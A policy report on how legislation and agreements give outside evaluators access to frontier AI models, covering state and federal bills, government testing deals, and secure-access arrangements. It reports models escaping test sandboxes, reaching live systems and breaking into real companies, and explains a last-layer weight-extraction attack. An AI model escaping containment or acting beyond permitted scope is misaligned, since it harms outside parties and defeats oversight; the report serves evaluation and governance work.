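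An auditor can probably insist on transcripts, configuration records and logs, and has a reasonable case for a supervised repeat of a test when the framework contains a measurable claim. A demand for a copy of the weights would almost certainly fail, because an auditor can verify everything in Section 10 without one. Access to the version without safeguards is the hardest to predict. A company that promised to test that version would struggle to argue that it is irrelevant, but it can offer the test results instead of access.

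This gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" gives the auditor little to verify, which means that little access is reasonably necessary.

Two other provisions could help evaluators indirectly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the signed version, requires the framework to cover the company's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor can check whether outside evaluators got the access the company promised them. In the engrossed text, a company doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for research or evaluation, so lending an unreleased model to a tester doesn't oblige the company to publish a report on it.

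The act lets the company impose security protocols, including on-premises review and a ban on removing or copying materials. The engrossed text doesn't require these protocols to be reasonable, and Latham & Watkins' summary of the signed law mentions no such requirement. An auditor allowed to read thousands of transcripts only on the company's premises, without taking notes, would have to argue that this doesn't amount to access.

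### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts bill combines a yearly audit, which copies the Illinois clause almost word for word, with a separate evaluation of the models. The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill's text as *Amendment S.3228* (2026) in July. Its access clauses are the same as those in S.3224, the amendment Senator Rush had offered the day before.

An evaluator would have to assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking into account the models' capabilities, the ways someone might misuse them and the developer's safeguards. It would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and review the developer's latest risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate. For this work it would get:

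- all materials reasonably necessary, with unredacted versions of published documents;
- access to the developer's "most capable frontier models";
- the chance to ask relevant questions and receive "reasonable responses".

The developer could impose security protocols like those in Illinois, but here they must be reasonable.

The bill's evaluation clause lists models among the materials, but its audit clause doesn't. A court would probably conclude that the legislature meant only evaluators to have them. An Illinois company could also cite this difference, but another state's unfinished bill is weak evidence of what Illinois legislators meant.

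The evaluation clause directs evaluators to take the developer's safeguards into account, but it doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. A developer might therefore offer access only to the ordinary product. The evaluator could reply that testing the product with its safeguards on can't measure the threat from a stolen copy of the model. A helpful-only model is also arguably the "most capable" version, since it does things that the released one refuses to do. *Economic Development Bill*, a summary of the amendment by state senator Will Brownsberger, describes "in-depth, independent safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with access only through a chat window. An evaluator would have more trouble getting its own copy of the weights, because the bill expressly allows on-premises review.

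A more serious gap is the bill's definition of a frontier model, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 didn't reach it. If a developer's best model falls below the threshold, the developer's "most capable *frontier* model" could be an older or weaker one, and the evaluator would have no clear right to access the best one. The attorney general would review the definition every year but could only recommend changes to it.

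The right to ask questions would be valuable. Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from interviews, and an outsider can't request a checkpoint without knowing it exists. The Illinois access clause doesn't include this right.

Evaluators would also publish their own reports within 30 days of delivering them to the developer. The public version could omit trade secrets and material that threatens cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The bill doesn't specify who decides what can be omitted, so evaluators would have to settle that in their contracts.

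### How often evaluators would come

Under the evaluation schedule, a developer can need fewer evaluations if it publishes risk reports more often. It must update its risk report at least every 180 days, engage an evaluator within 30 days of each report, and have an evaluation at least every 120 days. If it publishes reports on day 0 and day 180, it needs one evaluation by day 30 and another between days 180 and 210. Those are at least 150 days apart, so it needs an extra evaluation in between, which makes about four a year. If it published a report every 120 days instead, three evaluations a year would be enough.

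The bill also has conflicting start dates for the evaluations. One section starts them on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer qualifies, whichever is later. Another delays the whole chapter, including the evaluations, until 1 July 2027. The legislators negotiating the final version would need to fix this.

Massachusetts may not enact its proposed requirement for independent AI evaluations. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 on 8 July, without any rules on frontier AI. The chambers appointed three negotiators each on 30 July, but the talks were still stuck on 3 December. Michlewitz, a House negotiator, said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in such talks, while his Senate counterpart, Rodrigues, was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey would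 also have to accept the AI rules, which weren't in her original proposal.

### The dispute over Massachusetts

Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). It wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. OpenAI and Google disagree, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the Illinois bill, so they disagree mainly about the evaluations.

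OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. The bill's text gives this argument little support, because it doesn't require an evaluation before a release, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development. Evaluations could still cause some delay by taking up staff time. But the lack of a pre-release requirement is also a weakness of the bill, because an evaluator might first see a model months after its release, whereas the EU Code would have required outside testing beforehand.

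Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison fairly describes the difference in depth, but OpenAI already has some experience of the deeper kind of testing, because it lets AISI test its models with safeguards switched off before release. Massachusetts would make such testing compulsory, frequent and partly public.

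OpenAI's other complaint, that differing state rules cause confusion, is stronger. Developers would have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and Massachusetts but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Audits are less of a problem. The Illinois and Massachusetts clauses are so similar that one audit could probably satisfy both. A federal law could override the state rules altogether.

Anthropic gives up less by supporting the bill than some rivals would, because it already publishes risk reports and has METR review them, which is close to what the bill would require. Its support is therefore limited evidence that every developer could comply easily.

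During the Illinois debate, the trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that mandatory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing of the act and the start of audits, which partly addresses the objection. But Latham & Watkins still expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence.

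The same objection is much stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations, which would start sooner and need scarcer skills. Suppose the law covered five developers. The bill defines three types of catastrophic risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without supervision, and escape from human control. With three rounds a year, evaluators would have to complete

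5 × 3 × 3 = 45

risk assessments a year, or 60 with four rounds. One organisation could cover several risks at once, but it couldn't depend financially on the developer, which might exclude a small firm with one large client. And unlike the EU Code, the bill has no exemption for a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

The Senate anticipated the shortage. The attorney general would set qualification standards, explore licensing, and fund new evaluators if the legislature provides the money. But this plan isn't due until a year after the act takes effect, so the first evaluations could happen before anyone has defined a qualified evaluator. Starting the evaluations a year later would solve most of this problem.

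### Penalties and refused access

| State | Required outside review | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Attorney general | $1 million |
| New York | None | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Yearly audit from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Massachusetts (proposed) | Yearly audit, and an evaluation at least every 120 days | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

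These sums are small for the companies involved. $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, and 0.01% for one with $30 billion.

In California and New York, an evaluator has no right to access a developer's models unless the developer's framework promised it. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the promise.

An Illinois auditor can't sue either, but it has some leverage. Section 10, the section under audit, requires the company to give the auditor access, so a refusal is itself a failure to comply. If the failure is material, the auditor must describe it in the report. Under ordinary auditing standards, an auditor that can't get enough evidence qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. The attorney general could then argue that the company never had the required audit performed, a violation that Levi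 and colleagues list as carrying a fine. An auditor that takes these steps risks losing the client, because the company can hire someone else the following year and the act's protections against retaliation cover only employees.

An evaluator in Massachusetts could say in its own report that a developer refused it access, but it's less clear that the state could penalise the refusal. The bill's penalty clause covers missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. It doesn't mention refusing access, or even failing to engage an evaluator. The attorney general might be able to penalise these failures through regulations, which the bill allows, or by arguing that a developer with no evaluation has failed to publish the required link to the report. It would be simpler for the negotiators to add both failures to the penalty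 clause.

The bill may also give evaluators some protection. It bars a developer from discriminating against "any person" who has made a disclosure under the chapter, and lets a court award legal fees to someone who wins a suit over a violation. An evaluator that lost its contract after reporting a refusal to the attorney general could try to rely on this clause. But it appears among rules written for employees, and a court might well decide that it protects only them.

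## US federal proposals and government testing agreements

Neither the US nor the British government has a general legal power to test an AI model before its release, so their evaluators depend on agreements with developers. These agreements can provide extensive access. AISI, for example, has tested models without safeguards. Several proposals in Congress would make some access compulsory, but the most detailed would give it to private auditors and licensed verifiers, not to the government.

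### Testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

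By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI tests models before and after release, and developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies. Few private evaluators can offer classified testing. To check whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret.

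NIST's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, weights or a minimum testing period. It says developers "frequently" provide versions without full safeguards, which implies that CAISI sometimes gets only the version with them. No law requires a developer to sign an agreement, and Meta isn't among the five companies that have. The announcement also mentions no penalty for withholding a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders know roughly how many evaluations CAISI has done, but not which developers gave it enough access.

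### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

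A developer can decline at every step. It doesn't have to ask whether its model is covered, or to share a model that is. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days would still be within the order's terms. The EU Code's 20 business days are about as long, but are normally a minimum.

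The order doesn't specify which version of a model the government should get or how deeply officials may examine it. Coverage depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, so one that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework.

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It says a developer might hesitate because taking part could expose it to probing questions about its model's architecture, training data and safety tests, and because a federal collection of such details could attract attackers.

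In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It also objected that the order doesn't publicly define a covered model or set criteria for trusted partners. It recommended using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. That would make the NSA's decisions more credible, but it wouldn't help if a developer refused to share its model.

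The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, presumably Mythos 5, which was subject to US export controls for a time. This power may make developers more cooperative, but it only lets officials restrict who can use a model and doesn't entitle them to examine it.

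### Three proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). They reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing their own bill.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
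| Who gets access | Licensed verifiers | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Disputed |
| Depth | "Sufficient access to company materials" | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Not settled |
| Timing | No fixed interval in the official summary | Yearly audit; verifier's report at least every six months | Not settled |
| Enforcement | Verifiers refer violations to attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders | Government could block a release |
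| State law | Overrides rules on model development for three years | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on certain risks from models |
| Status | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee | No published text; talks stalled in September |

### Licensed verifiers in the House bills

Under the June draft, CAISI would license "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO to check that they follow their safety frameworks and that the frameworks are adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls this "a form of third-party audit". The phrase "company materials" suggests documents more than models, a weakness it shares with the Illinois clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan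 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that state frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly outside compliance audits of large frontier developers, which it defines as those with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO for continuing assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

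The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would give both the auditor and the IVO timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work. Including personnel is a clear improvement on Illinois, whose access clause gives the auditor no right to question staff.

"Systems" is harder to interpret. The bill doesn't define the word, and its access clauses don't mention weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. A developer could argue that a model isn't a system, because another clause refers to a developer's "model, system, or operations". An IVO could reply that licence applicants must list the benchmarks they propose to use, and that running a benchmark on a model requires access to it. The IVO's argument seems stronger. The Under Secretary could also settle the question through the regulations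 the bill calls for on minimum requirements for assessments.

The IVO also has a stronger claim to access than an Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the developer's framework is good enough. Vague promises in the framework would therefore give the IVO a reason to ask for more access.

Any security rules a developer imposed on an IVO would have to be "reasonable" and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. The compliance auditor would get less protection, since the developer could ban note-taking and copying, as in Illinois.

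The assessments would cover internal use as well as released models. The IVO would decide how often to report, within the six-month limit, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. But the bill doesn't require an assessment before a release. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first available IVO got its licence to comply. If licensing took three months, the first IVO might not start work until 21 months after the bill became law.

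Refusing access to an IVO is expressly a violation, which the Massachusetts proposal fails to make clear. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek a fine and a court order. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, a full year of refusal at $1 million a day would cost

$365 million / $30 billion ≈ 1.2%

of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover. The court order may matter more than the money, because it could get the IVO in while the model is still in use.

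Federal officials could read the IVO's unredacted reports and supporting material but would get no right to test models themselves. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days, and violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

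The most serious gap is again the compute threshold, which the bill sets at 10^26 operations, as the state laws do. The Under Secretary could raise this figure but not lower it.

The bill's effect on state law is also controversial. Its sponsors present a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and probably the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) considers it the strongest federal proposal so far. But in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of mostly favourable reactions from the same office, AVERI asks that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.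 That seems reasonable, since the federal audits wouldn't be due until a year after the bill became law, and the IVOs could take longer.

The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators considered a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it deems unsafe, Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A company could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court.

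A power to block a model doesn't give the government a right to test it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer could presumably respond with its own test results. If the government then had to defend a block in court, it might have little evidence beyond what the developer chose to supply.

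Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the main dispute as being over who runs the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for tests at the national laboratories that would cover cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, has suggested a role for "independent judges".

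In October Cantwell published her own framework, which combines these approaches. It calls for continuous testing by the government and third parties, with independent audits to confirm compliance. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that tests for weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape test environments. This division of labour is sensible and matches the experience CAISI and METR already have. But the framework has no legislative text and doesn't specify penalties, so it's unclear how deep the testers' access would be or what would happen if a developer refused.

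The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

### Access by agreement in the United Kingdom

AISI has no statutory power to inspect a model either. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding, which normally aren't legally binding, with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI has still tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 with some safeguards disabled, and three OpenAI models with their cyber classifiers off. Its published cyber tests of these versions needed only black-box access, so they don't show whether a developer would let AISI fine-tune an unreleased model or examine its activations.

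The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and in December 2026 AISI still needed developers' cooperation to test their models on its hardest cyber range.

### Voluntary and statutory access compared

Voluntary access can go deeper than a law requires because both sides gain from it. For example, OpenAI learned something about GPT-6.2 Astra from AISI's cyber range that would have been expensive to find out alone. The two sides can also keep trusting each other after a serious mistake. One of OpenAI's models took unsanctioned action online during an AISI test, and within four months OpenAI was again letting AISI test a model without safeguards. A company that had given access only under a legal order might well have used the incident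 to contest the next order.

Even in the EU, where the Commission can order access, hands-on testing so far seems to have come from developers cooperating, as when they gave access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The case against relying on agreements is that somebody can always change them. CAISI's first agreements changed after a new administration took office, and companies could have quietly left METR's pilot. Access can also be short, like the week AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It can depend on a third party too, as with the export controls on Mythos 5, which is a particular problem for AISI because it mostly tests American models.

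In none of these cases did a developer cut off a government institute because of a bad result. Such a case would be much stronger evidence against voluntary access, but an institute that hoped to get access to the next model would have a reason to keep the dispute quiet.

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This argument is strongest for companies that never sign an agreement, because cooperation between AISI and OpenAI does not help anyone test an unreleased model from a developer that wants to keep evaluators out.

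A law could reduce access if developers treated its access clause as a limit and stopped offering more. Legislators can reduce that risk by making the statutory right a minimum and leaving existing agreements in place. The EU already has a similar arrangement, in which ENISA can test what developers offer and the Commission can order access if the offers stop.

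## Giving access without losing the weights

A developer can close an evaluator's account, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights, which a thief could run and alter without any filters. Most evaluation methods require access to a model's outputs or internals, but not a copy outside the developer's control. A law can therefore grant deep access without making developers hand over the weights, as long as the two sides can agree on where the work happens, what evaluators may take away and who may watch them work.

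### What can go wrong

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk, but access can also help someone imitate a model. In distillation, a company trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to MeriTalk, US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack on Gemini involving only 100,000 queries.

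An evaluator who collects 30,000 answers to rule out a rare failure has far fewer than were taken from Anthropic, but nearly a third as many as were taken in the attack on Gemini. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a model's written reasoning as a prime target for this kind of copying. Transcripts that include a model's raw reasoning therefore need better protection than ordinary answers.

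Evaluators who attack a model's safeguards produce a list of ways past them. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaking this list, or the data an evaluator used to fine-tune away a model's refusals, could help attackers. Someone working for the evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards.

Even if an evaluator is honest, dishonest outsiders can gain access through it. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's past practices, and it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. The contractor wasn't an evaluator, but evaluators' staff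 hold similar credentials. The group apparently could use the model but didn't obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

Any arrangement for testing a model that is good at hacking has to contain the model as well as restrict the people testing it, because the model can break out by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to copy itself out in the three incidents it investigated.

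### Working out a model's design from its answers

An ordinary interface can leak part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The attack relied on the shape of that layer. A language model ends its calculation with h hidden values, where h is the model's width, and the last layer turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. If Q is a table of scores from many prompts, W the last layer and H the hidden values, then

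Q = W × H, so the rank of Q is at most h.

After about h prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier lists. An attacker can find the width, h, by seeing when this starts to happen. A standard decomposition of Q then gives the last layer, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but users could add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this to push a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had scores for every token. They found the exact width of one version of GPT-3.5 for about $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000. They chose not to extract that layer in order to protect the weights. OpenAI had approved the experiments, and it confirmed the widths they found.

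The attack recovered only a model's last layer. In LLaMA 65B, that layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical consequences of having the last layer stolen.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return the log-probability of only the token the model chose, and no longer let users add a bias. These restrictions also prevent evaluators from using such an interface to find out how likely a harmful sentence is when the model hasn't produced it.

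The restrictions didn't fully stop the leak. Ellis and colleagues estimated models' width, depth and total size from single log-probabilities and the time a model takes to start answering. On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, so a trillion-weight model could appear to have 470 billion weights or 1.5 trillion. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million, and a developer should notice the traffic.

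An evaluator with full log-probabilities needs none of these tricks. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a procedure for calculating the output layer's parameters from log-probabilities. Competitors would like to know a model's width and size, so developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities from the public. That is a weak reason to withhold them from a vetted evaluator, who can agree by contract not to do the calculation and couldn't run the model with the output layer alone.

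### Why the analysis has to come to the model

Activations and gradients raise a more practical problem, which is their size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The weights take up 1 terabyte (TB) and fit on a portable drive. Suppose also that the model has 100 layers and passes 16,384 values through each one for every token, at two bytes per value. Its activations then come to

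16,384 × 2 × 100 ≈ 3.3 million bytes, or 3.3 megabytes (MB), per token.

A test with 1,000 prompts and about 1,000 tokens per prompt produces about 3.3 TB of activations, more than three times the size of the model. The text of the same test would take up about 4 MB.

An evaluator rarely needs to take all this away. To check whether a model recognises tests, it might train a probe on the activations and keep only the probe and its scores. If the evaluator's program runs next to the model, the developer can allow it to read everything and still limit what it sends out. Here is what would fit under a limit of 1 gigabyte (GB) for a whole evaluation:

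| Data | Approximate size | Fits under 1 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe for one layer | 33 kilobytes | Yes |
| 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each | 60 MB | Yes |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | No |
| One full gradient, with a value for every weight | At least 1 TB | No |

A thief who used the entire allowance to smuggle out weights would get 0.1% of them, so stealing them all would take 1,000 evaluations, or 500 if the weights were compressed to four bits each. The developer has to enforce the limit outside the program, on the machine's network connection, and add up usage across visits and accounts.

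A limit on outgoing data protects the weights because they are large, but it protects little else. A working jailbreak may be a paragraph long, and a model's width is a single number. Sixty megabytes of answers with raw reasoning might also be useful for distillation. To protect this information, the developer has to rely on the evaluator's honesty and security.

### Five arrangements

The table goes from the most to the least protective for the developer.

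| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the evaluator can do | What can leak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Developer's servers | Send prompts, perhaps to a version without safeguards; sometimes see probabilities or fine-tune | Answers, jailbreaks, hints about architecture | Routine |
| Evaluator's code beside the model | Developer's servers | Also analyse activations and gradients with its own programs | The same, plus anything hidden in the results | Components exist, but no standard service |
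| Supervised room | Developer's servers | Whatever the developer's tools and permissions allow | What visitors remember or note down | Routine in other industries, new in AI |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted in a protected machine, often in a cloud | Run code that both sides have approved | Approved results, or more if the chip or software has a flaw | Pilots |
| Transfer of the weights | Evaluator's machines | Anything | The weights | Very rare for closed frontier models |

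**A restricted interface** is enough for most of the tests that evaluators currently run, including AISI's cyber-range tests with the filters off. The developer can cap the number of requests and cut off a compromised account within minutes. The interface's main weakness is that the evaluator sees only what it returns.

**Running the evaluator's code beside the model** solves the data problem. Commercial fine-tuning already works a little like this, since the customer uploads training examples and the provider runs the training on its own servers. White-box evaluators need more freedom because they supply the program as well as the data. The developer then has to make sure the program can't open a network connection or disguise weights as results. It could restrict the program to a list of approved mathematical functions, none of which can send data anywhere. But reviewing the code takes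 time, and the developer learns how the evaluator's tests work.

**A supervised room** avoids some of this because the evaluator can use the tools the developer's staff already have. Charnock and colleagues list precautions common in other industries, such as escorts, background checks, a record of every file a visitor opens and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. METR's staff have worked on Anthropic's premises with company equipment, which shows a developer can accommodate outsiders, though METR wasn't testing unreleased models there. The evaluator gives up most of its secrecy, since the developer owns the computers and can record everything typed on them.

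**A secure enclave** is meant to protect both sides. It's a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the agreed software.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key built in at the factory. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expected.
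3. The developer sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the code that will run. Either can black out secret parts, provided that those parts call only functions from an approved list.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

In an early trial, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and AISI supplied questions from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place.

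The pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 used real confidential material from both sides. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, the evaluation institute, provided unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private questions on the same model. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, citing a 2023 post by the chipmaker Nvidia. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computation.

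The evaluators still had to trust Google more than an enclave is meant to require. An enclave's security depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google's own service also checked the chip's signature. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, report these gaps. Using another company's cloud would close some of them, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

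Size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with 1 TB of weights would need at least 13, linked by encrypted connections, just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that companies already sell a related service, and cites a Microsoft product that runs language models in protected machines. The technology seems close to ready for testing smaller models on secret questions. The pilot didn't test fine-tuning or the analysis of activations, so it's weaker evidence that an enclave can support those.

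Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain a dangerous model, because the machine would halt if the model tried to change its own software. That might work against tampering inside the enclave, but it wouldn't help if the approved software mistakenly gave the model internet access, as happened in several tests in 2026.

**Transferring the weights** gives the evaluator complete freedom and privacy. It is normal for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For closed models, Trask and colleagues write that direct access to the weights tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its test questions secret.

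Each extra copy adds a place to steal from. If every holder had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, a developer with copies at five evaluators would face a risk of

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%.

The real figure could be higher, because few evaluators can afford the security of a large AI company. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a variation in which a trusted third party holds both the model and the questions. This would require only one extra copy, but both sides would have to trust the host, which would itself become an attractive target.

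Transferring the weights to an evaluator is hard to justify when the evaluator could run the same tests with code placed alongside the model. The case for transfer is strongest when a regulator has good reason to think the developer is tampering with the tests.

### Who keeps the logs

The arrangements that best protect a developer's weights tend to be the worst for keeping an evaluator's tests secret. Developers want logs so they can detect theft and misuse, but they can also read the test questions in those logs.

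Both sides have good evidence for their concern. Anthropic searched stored transcripts of its tests and discovered that its models had broken into real companies. The two companies it had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so the break-ins might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

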